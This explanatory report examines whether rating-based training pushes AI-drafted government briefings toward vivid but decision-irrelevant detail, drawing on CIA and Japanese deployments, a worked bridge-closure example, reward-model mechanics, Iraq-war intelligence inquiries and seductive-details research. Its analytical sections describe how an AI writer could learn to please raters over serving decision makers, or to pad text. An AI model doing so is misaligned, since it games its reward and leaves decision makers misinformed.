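# Rewarding interestingness over relevance in AI-written briefings for decision makers

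## What is the difference between an interesting briefing and a relevant one?

A briefing is a short document or talk that prepares a person for a decision or for events they may have to act on. Ministers, generals, company directors and heads of government rely on briefings because most of what they decide about is too large or too remote to study firsthand. Language models, AI systems that generate text, now draft some of these documents. Developers train and test many such models using scores that people or other models give to samples of their writing. These scores record what the scorer preferred, which may differ from what would help someone choose well. A draft can please a scorer with details that have no bearing on any decision.

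Scores may favour interesting but irrelevant details over duller facts that bear on the decision. Training on those scores could then produce briefings that people enjoy but that leave them badly prepared. Few researchers have tested this directly, and much of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields, such as the history of intelligence agencies, the psychology of learning and the study of automatic summaries.

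Interestingness is a detail's power to attract and hold attention, whether or not it bears on the decision. A fact is decision-relevant if it could change which option the reader should choose or how confident they should be in that choice.

### Who reads briefings, and where AI drafts them

The reader of a briefing has handed part of the work to somebody else. *AI and expertise*, an article from the in-house research centre of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, defines intelligence as decision makers delegating their senses and sense-making to a service in order to reduce uncertainty. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a transport minister cannot climb under a bridge to inspect it. They can judge the prose of a briefing, but they cannot easily see what the writer left out. The choice of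 facts therefore matters more in a briefing than in most kinds of writing.

The CIA expects AI to do some of that work. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said on 9 April 2026 that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into the software its analysts use. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes him as saying "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," but he said it will help them draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Key judgments are the short conclusions at the head of an intelligence assessment, the part a busy reader is most likely to read. Ellis added that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes that report as written by AI with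 no human involvement, and reports that AI co-workers will be in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The speech is good evidence of the agency's plans and some evidence of use, but it doesn't cover how well the drafts serve their readers.

"Only people can decide which path to follow," CIA director John Ratcliffe said in June 2026, in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*. This is only partly reassuring, because a person who decides from a draft relies on what the draft contains. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, attributes to Ellis four questions about AI-assisted analysis: how to source and validate it, how much confidence to attach to it, how to tell machine synthesis from human judgement, and which standards should govern its use in finished reports. The list doesn't include which facts a draft should keep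 or drop, unless the question about standards covers that.

Japan has moved faster, and in public. Apolitical, a site for public servants, explains that members of Japan's parliament, the Diet, submit questions in advance and officials across the ministries write the answers. On 3 April 2026 the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, announced that AI would help draft these answers, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*. By 27 May he was telling the upper house that Gennai, the government's AI system, had drafted the answer he was giving, as Digital Today relayed from the Japanese press. A draft answer is similar to a briefing because it prepares a minister for an event where he must speak, though he may have no options to choose between.

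At the end of October, Japan's Digital Agency opened a prototype application that covers the whole job of preparing parliamentary answers to the roughly 180,000 officials who use Gennai. It breaks down the question, searches past answers, writes a draft, predicts follow-up questions and looks for contradictions with earlier statements. Officials must check the draft against the evidence and settle the final text. The workload makes the motive easy to understand. 日本時事新聞's *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援 デジタル庁が源内で試行開始 来年1月の通常国会で本格提供* (2026), a Japanese news report, states that on committee days in the spring of 2026, officials finished the last answer at 1:27 a.m. on average, after about seven hours of work.

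To evaluate the prototype, the agency recruited 102 experienced officials from 16 ministries, who commented on the screen layout, the ease of use and the functions they needed. In a survey after they had tried it, about 80% of those who replied said they wanted to use it. These ratings came from the people who would draft with the tool, not from the ministers who speak from the drafts, and nobody has yet reported whether the ministers answered any better. The agency plans to examine the quality of the output during the autumn session, before the full launch in January 2027.

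British officials have had ready-made prompts for AI drafts since 2025. In *Ministers* (Murray, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, a technology minister pointed to government guidance on prompting AI to draft ministerial submissions, the papers on which ministers base decisions. Officials must read the draft through and check that it is accurate and "relevant to their policy work". That test is looser than relevance to the minister's decision, since almost any fact about bridges, for example, is relevant to the work of a team responsible for bridges.

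It is hard to establish how often British ministers now read AI drafts. The Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify the text (Thomas 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). Not every government takes this approach. Irish departments let civil servants use certain AI tools but forbid using them to generate answers to members of parliament or the media, Hosford reported in August (2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*).

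Officials use AI to read source material, so it can also shape a briefing before anyone starts writing. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, of the University of Cambridge, applied four ways of doing this to 63 United Nations texts. According to Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, they found no technical criterion for preferring one. They call the choice a governance decision because it shapes the evidence a government will act on.

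### Four properties of a fact

Suppose that a transport minister must decide tonight whether to close an old road bridge. An engineer suspects a crack in the main girder. The material for the briefing, all of it invented here, includes four facts:

- In the winter of 1987 a lorry skidded on ice and broke through the parapet, and the driver climbed out of the cab as it hung over the river.
- Last week a university team announced a paint that changes colour over hidden cracks. Nobody has applied it to this bridge.
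- The country has a repair backlog of several thousand bridges.
- A strain gauge on the girder, fitted with an alarm, stayed silent overnight.

The lorry driver's escape is vivid, meaning concrete, emotional or pictorial. The paint is novel because the minister did not know about it. The backlog has general importance because it matters to a great many people and to the minister's work over the coming years. Only the silent gauge, the dullest of the four, is relevant to the decision at hand.

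These properties are easy to confuse because they often occur together. A photograph of a crack that opened this morning would be vivid, new, important and relevant, so a writer who chose it for any of those reasons would have chosen well. When the properties occur separately, a writer who looks for vividness picks the lorry, and one who looks for general importance picks the backlog. The second error is harder to notice because a paragraph on the national backlog looks more serious than an anecdote.

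Relevance depends on the particular decision being made, so a reader who doesn't know what the minister has to decide can't tell which facts are relevant, however carefully they read. The backlog is relevant to setting next year's repair budget, and the escape of 1987 is relevant to deciding whether to pay for a stronger parapet. A reader who doesn't know the decision can still see vividness in the text itself, and can judge novelty and general importance from a decent knowledge of the world.

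A rough test of relevance is to imagine that the fact were false. If the alarm had sounded, the minister would have had reason to think differently about the girder, but the girder would be in the same state even if the lorry driver had stayed at home that day in 1987.

### What a fact is worth

Decision theory turns this test into a number. The value of information is how much a fact is expected to improve the outcome of a decision:

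Value of a fact = (expected loss of the best choice without the fact) − (expected loss of the best choice with it)

An expected loss is the average of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. The expected loss with the fact is calculated before anyone knows what the fact will turn out to be. For each possible finding, one works out the best choice and the expected loss from that choice given the finding, then averages these losses, weighting each by the probability of the finding.

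Suppose closing the bridge causes a loss of 10, in arbitrary units, by disrupting traffic and trade. Leaving it open causes no loss if the bridge is sound and a loss of 200 if it is cracked. The chance of a crack is 10%, so leaving it open has an expected loss of 0.1 × 200 = 20, compared with a certain loss of 10 from closing it. Without more information, the minister should close the bridge.

The strain gauge alarm sounds for 90% of cracked bridges and 20% of uncracked ones. Given a 10% initial chance of a crack, the alarm will sound with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 and stay silent with probability 0.73. The chance of a crack rises to 0.09/0.27, or one third, if the alarm sounds, and falls to 0.01/0.73, or about 1.4%, if it doesn't.

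| Gauge | Probability | Chance of a crack | Expected loss if open | Loss if closed | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 0.27 | 33% | 66.7 | 10 | Close |
| Alarm silent | 0.73 | 1.4% | 2.7 | 10 | Leave open |

A minister who knows the gauge result can expect a loss of 0.27 × 10 + 0.73 × 2.7, or 4.7, so the result is worth 10 − 4.7 = 5.3. A perfect inspection would be worth 9, since the minister would then close the bridge only in the one case in ten where it is cracked. One line in the briefing reporting the result from a cheap gauge is therefore worth more than half as much as a perfect inspection.

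All of this value comes from the nights when the alarm stays silent, because the minister can then leave the bridge open and cut his expected loss by 7.3. When the alarm sounds, he closes the bridge, which he would have done anyway. The sentence "the alarm did not sound" therefore changes his decision, but a writer looking for material would be quickest to cut it.

The story of the lorry driver's escape is worth nothing to the minister's decision. Ice caused the accident, so the story is equally likely whether the bridge is cracked or sound. After reading it, the minister should still put the chance of a crack at 10% and still close the bridge, at a loss of 10. The story is worthless because of this equal likelihood, not because it is vivid. An equally vivid story about a cab that dropped through a widening gap in the deck could be worth a good deal.

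A fact can also be real evidence and still have no value for the choice. Suppose that a certain kind of accident appears in the records of 40% of cracked bridges and 20% of sound ones. An accident on record raises the chance of a crack to 18%, and a clean record lowers it to about 8%. Leaving the bridge open would cost 36 on average if there is an accident on record and 15 if there isn't. Closing it costs 10, so the minister closes it tonight either way. The accident record is still decision-relevant in the sense used here, because it changes how confident he should be. His confidence affects how soon he sends a diver to look at the piers and how he answers when a haulage company complains. But a briefing with room for one fact should include the gauge result.

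The value of the gauge result also depends on the cost of closing the bridge. If a second bridge stood next to the old one and closing the old one cost only 2, the minister should close it even when the alarm stays silent. If closing cost 70, he should leave it open even when the alarm sounds. In both cases the result would be worth nothing to him because it wouldn't change his decision. It has value only when closing costs between about 2.7 and 66.7. The sentence about the gauge is word for word the same in every case, so a reader can't tell from it how much the result is worth.

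No ministry has figures this precise, and officials rarely know the chance of a crack to within a factor of two. The arithmetic is useful mainly because it makes the writer name the options and ask which finding would change the reader's choice. It also assumes an ideal reader who has unlimited time and gives each fact the weight it deserves. For that reader no fact has negative value, because he can ignore whatever doesn't help, so the lorry driver's story does no harm. But a minister who is frightened by the story and closes the bridge even though the alarm is silent takes a loss of 10, the same as if there were no gauge.

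### When an interesting opening pays

Real ministers skim briefings or leave them unread, though this section has so far assumed that the minister reads every word. The Cipher Brief's contributor observes that policymakers now take in intelligence alongside operational updates, open-source reporting and social media. They often decide faster than the old delivery cycles allow, including that of the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary for the US president. A fact in an unread document has no value, so any estimate of a briefing's value should include the chance that it will be read.

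Suppose the minister reads a dull briefing with probability 0.6 and one that opens with the lorry driver with probability 0.9. If both contain the gauge result, which is worth 5.3 when read, the dull briefing has an expected value of 0.6 × 5.3, or 3.2, and the vivid one has 0.9 × 5.3, or 4.8. The irrelevant story adds 1.6 to the briefing's value because it makes the minister more likely to read it. This is a strong argument for interestingness, since a writer who refuses on principle to hold the reader's attention may serve the reader worse than one who uses an anecdote.

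The case fails if the story displaces the gauge result, which can happen when a draft runs over its length limit and something has to be cut. Without the gauge result, the briefing yields 0, even if the minister reads all of it and remembers it for years.

The likelier outcome is between these two. The gauge result stays in the briefing, but the minister may not take it in because he is thinking about the dangling cab. If a minister who reads the dull version always takes in the result, the vivid version is better only if a minister who reads it has more than a 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, chance of taking it in. If that chance is one half, the vivid version yields 2.4 and the dull one is better. The probabilities are invented, but for any pair of them, an interesting opening helps only if it wins more readers than it distracts.

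A vivid opening can also be relevant. A writer who begins with an engineer watching the gauge all night, and the needle never reaching the red, gets the reader's attention and states the relevant fact in the same sentence. Not all material allows this, but when it does, interest and relevance don't conflict, and a rule against colourful writing would be a mistake.

### How ratings become training

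Raters, the people who score or compare AI outputs for training or evaluation, read both drafts to the end because that is their job. The minister might not, so raters can only guess how much a draft gains by being more likely to be read. The damage from a missing gauge result is just as hard for them to see unless they know that the gauge exists and what the minister has to decide.

Developers turn raters' choices into training in three steps. First, a rater sees two drafts written in response to the same request and picks the better one. An automated judge, a language model that does the rater's job, can pick instead and usually costs less. Second, developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which predicts raters' preferences. It takes any draft and returns a single number, the reward. Developers need it because training involves far more drafts than people could read.

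The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here A and B are the two drafts, rA and rB are the rewards that the reward model gives them, and P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the probability. The probability is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula's probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

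Suppose draft A includes the lorry driver but not the gauge result, draft B includes the gauge result but not the lorry driver, and raters pick A 70% of the time. The reward model must score A about 0.85 higher than B to fit those choices. But A is worth 0 to the minister and B is worth 3.2, even after allowing for the times he leaves it unread. The formula has no term for the cost of closing the bridge or the chance of a crack, so these can affect the rewards only if the raters knew them and considered them when choosing. The formula doesn't favour anecdotes. If raters had picked B 70% of the time, B would have scored about 0.85 higher. The 70% is an assumption, and finding out what raters actually prefer would take an experiment.

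In the third step, the developers tune the writing model. It produces drafts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the writing model to make drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times, so even a mild preference among raters can become a consistent pattern in the model's writing.

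## What happened when intelligence briefings were written to hold attention?

Intelligence agencies were adjusting briefings to their readers' reactions long before language models were trained on ratings. The best-known case is the President's Daily Brief, which US intelligence officers take each morning to the president and about six to two dozen other senior officials, depending on the administration. *First Callers* (Treverton, 2013), a study for the CIA's research centre, describes a working day around 1995. When the briefers returned from their morning rounds, the staff who assembled the brief asked how each reader had reacted, including whether they had asked questions or wanted more on anything. The staff planned the next day's items using these answers, interesting new material from secret sources, and what the newspapers suggested would be a hot topic.

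This cycle broadly resembles training on ratings. The staff could see a reader's interest within hours, but they could rarely see whether an item had led to a better decision, because the results might take years to appear and depend on many other things. People wrote all the briefings in this history. The evidence comes from official inquiries and officials' recollections, which are better for finding faults in a document than for determining how much those faults changed a decision.

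### Headlines and repetition before the Iraq war

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies wrongly reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and had gone back to making chemical ones. President George W. Bush asked a commission on weapons of mass destruction (WMD) to explain the errors. In its *Case Study* (2005) on Iraq, the WMD Commission blamed a shortage of intelligence and poor analysis, and found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts. Almost all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants, for example, came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

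Some of the faults lay in the format of the daily brief. The Commission thought the items were so short that they left little room to express doubt, and that headlines "designed to grab the reader's attention" left none. It saw only a limited selection of the items on Iraq, but some of their titles were more alarmist than the text could support. A briefing for the transport minister would have the same fault if it put the heading "Crack feared in main girder" above a paragraph about an alarm that had stayed silent all night. A minister who read only the headings would close the bridge, even if every word of the briefing were true.

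Repetition also did damage because, as the Commission warned, daily reports on one topic look like confirmation even when they all come from the same source. Some items credited several sources without making clear that the information relied very heavily on one of them.

Readers who mistake repeated reports from one source for independent evidence can become far too confident. In a hypothetical case, a reader starts with even odds that a weapons programme exists, and a certain kind of report is three times as likely to reach him if it does than if it doesn't. One such report should raise his estimate to 75%. Five reports from independent sources would each triple the odds, bringing them to 243 to 1, or 99.6%. But if one man supplied all five, and the last four only repeat the first, the estimate should stay at 75%. Someone who reads five short items on five mornings can't tell these cases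 apart unless the writers identify the source each time.

The Commission concluded that the daily brief had "likely" conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. "Likely" is the right word, because the commissioners read the items but didn't test what readers took from them. The headlines made the analysts' mistake look more certain, but even a sober brief would have told the president that Iraq had these weapons, because most analysts believed it did.

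The Commission proposed removing the claim from headlines. A title of two or three words, such as "North Korea-Nuclear", would let policymakers find the items that concerned them without obscuring the finer points of the text. Such a title can't overstate the finding, but a minister who reads only the headline would learn more from "Girder alarm silent overnight" than from "Bridge-Safety". A plain statement of the finding seems better unless editors can't resist adding drama, in which case the short label is safer.

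### How one question became many items

The commissioners also described how one person's questions could make a subject look important. When a senior official reads an item and asks the briefer about it, analysts write an answer, which typically goes out in the same format as the original. If the official keeps asking, another official might see ten items on one country in a month. Without knowing that a colleague's questions prompted most of them, that official may well conclude that the country has become a priority. The staff of the brief added to this by returning to subjects that had interested the president the last time they came up.

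Everyone in the loop acts reasonably. A question is often the best sign an analyst will get of what a reader needs, so it makes sense to answer it. Confusion starts when the answer reaches people who didn't ask. A line stating that the item answered a colleague's question, and whether it contained any new reporting, might have prevented some of that confusion.

Several senior officials told the Commission that they read the brief more to keep up with what the president was hearing than for its content, which often lacked especially critical information. Treverton found the same motive among officials under three presidents. The brief's devoted readership was therefore weak evidence of its quality, and judging an AI-written briefing by how many people open it has the same weakness.

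The Commission thought the loop also worsened "current intelligence bias", a tendency to favour the day's events over longer study. An update on yesterday's news fits easily on a page, but months of research are much harder to condense to that length. One senior intelligence officer said policymakers were sometimes surprised to find that longer reports gave a different view from the daily brief.

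The bias outlasted the Iraq inquiries. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that capacity for strategic analysis had lagged behind capacity for tactical work. They also noted a growing need for shorter, more digestible products, "perhaps at the expense of in-depth research". People confuse both novelty and vividness with relevance, and this bias favours novelty over vividness, so a dry paragraph about this morning's troop movements can push out a more useful one about the next five years.

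### Britain's 45-minute claim

On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. It included the now-notorious claim that some of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons were "deployable within 45 minutes of an order to use them". The dossier is an imperfect example of a briefing because it made a public case for a policy. Still, government papers on Iraq were the main source members of parliament (MPs) had when they voted on the war in March 2003.

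The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Decision to go to War in Iraq* (2003) traces the 45-minute claim to a report that the Secret Intelligence Service received from a single source in August 2002. Apparently nobody found corroboration for it. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, took it up in early September. According to the Foreign Office, the underlying assessment was that some weapons "could be delivered to units within 45 minutes of an order being issued". This referred to getting shells from a store to a gun crew, but a reader of the dossier could easily take it for the time needed to launch an attack.

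Expert witnesses thought the figure believable but dull. Terence Taylor, a former UN weapons inspector, said an army would probably keep filled munitions in temporary hiding places and bring them together with its artillery when the order came, so the timing was not unusual. Thomas Inch, a former scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, couldn't see why anyone had put the claim in. He said that once a shell is filled and ready, it makes no difference whether it is chemical or conventional.

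The claim nevertheless appeared four times, including in the executive summary and the foreword by the prime minister, Tony Blair. The Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that intelligence from one uncorroborated source did not warrant such prominence, and that Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, had played no part in including the claim. The committee never learned why the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee had given it so much weight, because the government didn't let MPs question him.

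Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, told the committee that hardly anyone had mentioned the claim in the parliamentary debates. If he was right, the claim may have swayed few votes, and its prominence on the page is poor evidence of its influence. The committee pointed out that his answer makes the four mentions harder to explain.

A year later, the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review, criticised the Joint Intelligence Committee for including the claim without explaining what it referred to. In a conclusion reprinted by The Independent, the reviewers said this had led to later suspicion that the claim was included for its "eye-catching character", but they did not endorse that suspicion. According to the Arms Control Association, they found "no evidence of deliberate distortion" by officials, though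 they thought the dossier had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified.

The drafters also left out an important caveat. A draft assessment of 9 September said that Britain's assessors "know little about Iraq's CBW work since late 1998", CBW being chemical and biological weapons. According to Salon (2004), the published dossier omitted that sentence and had a much softer passage, which said that the intelligence "adds significantly to the analysis already in the public domain". Admissions of ignorance make poor reading, but this one would have given readers reason to be less confident in much of the rest of the dossier. Blair instead told the Commons that the dossier was "extensive, detailed and authoritative", a description that the Butler Review criticised, according to PBS (2004).

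The damage came partly from reusing text written for readers who had different decisions to make. The Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, quotes the Butler Review's explanation that the September assessment was for military and other contingency planners, whom precautionary judgements suited. A commander deciding when soldiers should put on protective suits wants to know the shortest plausible warning time, even from a doubtful source. An MP deciding whether to go to war needs to know whether the weapons exist and how sure anyone is, and it is hard to see why any MP should have voted differently if the figure had been four hours. The drafters put judgements written for planners into the dossier, merged points and dropped caveats as they shortened the text.

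Weapons specialists on the Defence Intelligence Staff had objected that the claim was worded too strongly. They wanted it to begin "intelligence suggests" instead of "we judge", but did not argue for removing it. After the war, the Secret Intelligence Service withdrew the report behind the claim, along with others.

The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), its reply to the Butler report of the same title, lists what changed. Assessments now carry an "Assessment Base" box, which shows how much secret intelligence and other information they are based on. Officials also wrote a confidential guide to the limits of intelligence for its readers, and ministers promised to keep the government's case separate from the intelligence assessment in any future publication. The box reserves space for dull information, so an editor short of room can't quietly replace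 it with something livelier.

### What senior readers wanted

The officials in Treverton's study, who served under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, had varied tastes, and not all of them preferred short, exciting documents. Many valued the briefer more than the written brief, because they could ask the briefer questions. James Steinberg, Clinton's deputy national security adviser, put the relationship with the briefer at "about 75 percent of the value".

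Several readers of the president's daily brief preferred a cheaper rival, the State Department's Morning Summary, which they found edgier and more provocative. It relied less on exotic secret sources and offered more analysis. Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, began giving the president both. He called the daily brief "a short album of snapshots" and thought Clinton would probably have read one three times as long if it had offered more context. John Podesta, Clinton's chief of staff, wished it had included material on what was likely to happen a year ahead.

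George W. Bush's second term included something close to a trial of the alternative, in-depth briefing. From early 2007 his staff scheduled "deep dives", in which he questioned the analysts who knew a subject best, often after reading a short paper on it the night before. These conversations could run for half an hour or more. By September 2008 there had been almost 100, involving more than 200 analysts. Thomas Fingar, then in charge of analysis across the agencies, counted fewer than five that hadn't worked, though he was judging his own programme and may have been generous. But a busy president kept asking for depth, which is evidence against the idea that such readers reward only vivid writing.

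The same president also liked reading the threat matrix, a list of raw, mostly unchecked reports of possible attacks. His chief of staff, Joshua Bolten, thought it "ridiculous" for a president to try to read it, and later guessed that he had let more of this material through than necessary. One reader could want both the deep dive and the raw list, so it is risky to infer a fixed taste from either.

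Treverton closes with a warning about "headlines and factoids". The brief's most famous headline, "Bin Laden Determined to Strike US", appeared on 6 August 2001, five weeks before the September 11 attacks. The brief's editors added it, not the analysts who wrote the item. In eleven dry paragraphs, the analysts reported that bin Laden wanted to attack and might be trying to, but that the agencies had no specific indication of an attack on the United States. When the item became public in 2004, the headline caused more anger than anything in the text.

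This example is not a clear case against striking headlines, because the title accurately described bin Laden's intentions, which proved important. A label such as "Al-Qaeda-US" would have been worse. Treverton objects that a reader could take "determined" to mean that a strike was imminent. But Bush said afterwards that he already knew bin Laden meant America harm, and that he had wanted to know whether anything specific was going to happen. The headline eventually got plenty of attention, but it didn't include the time and place he was looking for.

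Other officials worried about what readers would remember. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state under George W. Bush, called the daily brief "one of the most dangerous things known to man", partly because the headline might be what people remember. Condoleezza Rice, as national security adviser, didn't want the president reading it without her in the room, in case a minor item got him "spun up". Bolten said the problem could begin with the analyst, who after a long search gets excited by one small piece of evidence, builds a conclusion on it and leaves out the intermediate steps, perhaps to save space. Asking readers to be more sceptical would come too late, because the analyst's excitement has already shaped the conclusion. All three spoke from experience, and none had measured what the president remembered.

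### What the writers stood to gain

An analyst whose career depended on getting items into the brief would have a strong reason to make them striking, but the evidence that careers depended on this is thin. Treverton reports that CIA officers prized the job of briefer and saw it as an almost certain step to high advancement, but that was a reward for dealing well with senior readers in person. Treverton offers no evidence that promotion depended on getting items into the brief. Fingar said that the CIA's analytic directorate was "almost totally geared" to producing for the daily brief, and that the brief didn't have room for even one item per analyst per year. This scarcity could make a published item prestigious, but it also means that managers could hardly have ranked most of their analysts by counting items.

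Fear of blame has better support as a motive. The Commission complained that the channels carrying terrorism intelligence to senior officials were "clogged with trivia", partly because agencies passed reports up to protect themselves from later accusations of having ignored them. One official said the bureaucracies were preparing for the next inquiry rather than the next attack. Treverton similarly says the daily brief let intelligence leaders claim later that they had told the president.

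Trivia of this sort is neither relevant nor interesting. Nobody included it to please the reader, and a rule against colourful writing wouldn't remove it. An AI system could learn the same habit if its raters penalised every omission but never padding.

### The ninety-page estimate

The agencies' longer reports, the opposite of the snappy daily items, also failed. Critics told the Commission that National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' formal joint assessments of a subject, were too long, read poorly and were liked by few of the people meant to use them. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq ran to 90 pages, almost twice the average.

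The document's length did harm in two ways. It discouraged readers from going beyond the Key Judgments at the front, which had fewer caveats than the body. It also suggested that the agencies had plenty of evidence for those judgments, when in fact they had very little, so readers could feel safe reading only the front.

This result suggests that putting the dull material back may not fix a briefing written to be interesting. A caveat on page 60 doesn't help a reader who stops at page 5, and it may do harm by making the briefing longer. A fact that could change the decision has to be where the reader will look, usually on the first page, where it competes for space with everything else that might go there.

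### How far this resembles training on ratings

Most of these failures involve overstatement or misplaced prominence. Iraq's weapons were plainly relevant to a decision about war, but the headlines made readers too sure of the claims about them, and the doubtful 45-minute figure got too much prominence. This is good evidence that writing for attention can spoil a briefing, but weaker evidence that it fills briefings with irrelevant anecdotes. The nearest examples of such anecdotes are Rice's minor items and the "exotically collected tidbits" that Treverton mentions, and neither he nor the officials he spoke to counted how often these displaced something better.

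An important fact can be lost for reasons other than dullness. Most US agencies believed that Iraq wanted a batch of aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. This match was dull but very useful for judging what the tubes were for. The Commission found that analysts set it aside because it didn't fit what they already believed, and treated Iraq's truthful explanation as a cover story. A system trained to prefer boring details might still have dismissed it.

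Unlike most raters who compare two AI drafts, a president knows which decisions are coming, can ask for more and may suffer for his mistakes. A rater's preference is therefore probably a worse guide to relevance than a president's question. But a rater who sees a single document can't start the loop in which one person's questions increase the coverage that others see. That danger applies more to AI systems that write a briefing every day and learn from what their readers open or ask about.

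Some intelligence officers now see similar pressures in their own software. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under tempo* (2026) that digital platforms which reward speed and legibility gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. The essay, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, regards this as a selection effect that nobody intends and that rarely shows up as an immediate error. Legibility is less conspicuous than vividness and is normally a virtue, but there is a risk that a clear paragraph with a firm conclusion will move through the system faster than an honest one with three reservations. In June the journal published a related warning, in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), that AI's confident language and orderly arguments can make it harder to judge whether the writer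 understands the subject. Readers of the daily brief could at least ask the briefer who delivered it.

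## What do vivid but irrelevant details do to a reader's understanding and judgement?

Richard Armitage's worry about headlines in the president's daily brief was about memory, and Condoleezza Rice's worry about its minor items was about judgement. Psychologists have run experiments on both since the 1970s, mostly with students reading human-written texts, so almost none of the results come from AI-written briefings. Ratings probably reflect readers' enjoyment more closely than either memory or judgement. A text can please readers but leave them badly informed, or misinform them without changing their decisions.

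### What readers remember

In educational psychology, a seductive detail is material that is interesting but irrelevant to what the reader should be learning. Garner, Gillingham and White (1989) set the pattern for later research with an experiment reported in *Effects of 'Seductive Details' on Macroprocessing and Microprocessing in Adults and Children*. They gave twenty adults three paragraphs on the differences among insects, and half of the adults read a version with extra statements that were interesting but unimportant. The experimenters then asked the adults for "just the really important information".

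Readers scored 93% on the main ideas without the seductive details and 43% with them. *Inconsistent seduction* (Tislar and Steelman, 2021) presents these figures as the share of readers who reported every main idea, but ten readers per group could only produce multiples of 10%. The figures make more sense as a share of ideas. If each of the three paragraphs had one main idea, ten readers could report 30 in total, and 28 and 13 out of 30 come to 93% and 43%. On either reading, the seductive details greatly reduced recall of the main ideas. Readers also listed some of these details as important. That is a worse mistake than forgetting, because a minister who made it would miss the silent gauge and also believe that the briefing was about the lorry.

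Twenty people are too few to establish the size of an effect, but *Keep it Coherent* (Sundararajan and Adesope, 2020) pooled 68 results from 58 papers, covering 7,521 people. Irrelevant details lowered scores by an average of g = 0.37 in studies that tested only memory, and by 0.41 in studies that tested both memory and transfer (applying what was learned to a new problem). Only six results concerned transfer alone, and they were inconclusive.

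The measure g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. The minus sign means that readers who saw the details did worse. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100, an effect of −0.37 lowers the average score by 5.6 points. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the reader of the plain version would score higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the details had no effect.

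A newer estimate is less than half that size. *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, a conference paper that pools 177 effects from 50 studies, reports an average of g = −0.16. With an effect of that size, the average reader scores 2.4 points lower on the same test, and a randomly chosen reader of the plain version outscores one who read the version with the added details 55% of the time. The paper's multilevel analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same study. The effect varied with sample size, language and teaching context, so the two averages may differ partly because they cover different studies.

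An average test score doesn't directly show how often a minister would take in the one fact he needs. Suppose that 80% of the people who read a plain briefing take in the gauge result, and that readers' understanding follows a bell curve. An effect of −0.16 would lower the 80% to about 75%, and −0.37 would lower it to 68%. Both losses are well below the one-third at which the lively opening stopped being worthwhile in the bridge example. If the classroom figures carried over, an anecdote that attracted many extra readers could be worth including. A loss as large as the one in the insect experiment would outweigh that benefit.

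Individual studies also disagree a good deal. Tislar and Steelman describe an earlier review by Günter Rey of 39 studies, of which 11 found the effect, 13 had mixed results and 15 didn't find it. In Rey's figures, seductive text did more than twice as much harm to transfer (0.65 of a standard deviation) as to memory (0.27). The newer meta-analysis instead found the most harm to comprehension, then recall, then transfer. This conflict matters because transfer is the outcome that most resembles a decision.

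Most of the studies used sessions of six to twelve minutes, according to *Seductive details inhibit learning*, a Washington State University press release on the work by Sundararajan and Adesope. The researchers regard this as a limitation because a typical class lasts 55 minutes. For briefings it is closer to a strength, since a minister may well spend about six to twelve minutes reading one. Irrelevant details harmed learning more on paper than on a screen, and more when they appeared next to an informative diagram.

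### Why an interesting detail might do harm

The simplest explanation is that readers have limited attention and give some of it to the irrelevant detail. The university's release gives the example of a lesson on how lightning forms, in which the teacher mentions a strike that killed 16 people at a church in Rwanda in 2018. Students who think about the church have less attention left for electric charge. Another possibility is that the story interrupts the text, so readers lose the chain of causes and have to find their place again. Or they may mistake the text for a piece on the dangers of lightning and interpret the rest of it that way.

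These explanations lead to different advice. If an anecdote mainly interrupts an argument, a writer can move it to the end. If it gives readers the wrong idea of the subject, the opening is the worst place for it, although a writer who wants to attract readers would put it there. Reading times could help to show whether a detail makes readers lose track of the argument or draws their attention away from it. Readers who have lost track should slow down on the sentence just after the detail, while distracted readers should spend less time on the main text.

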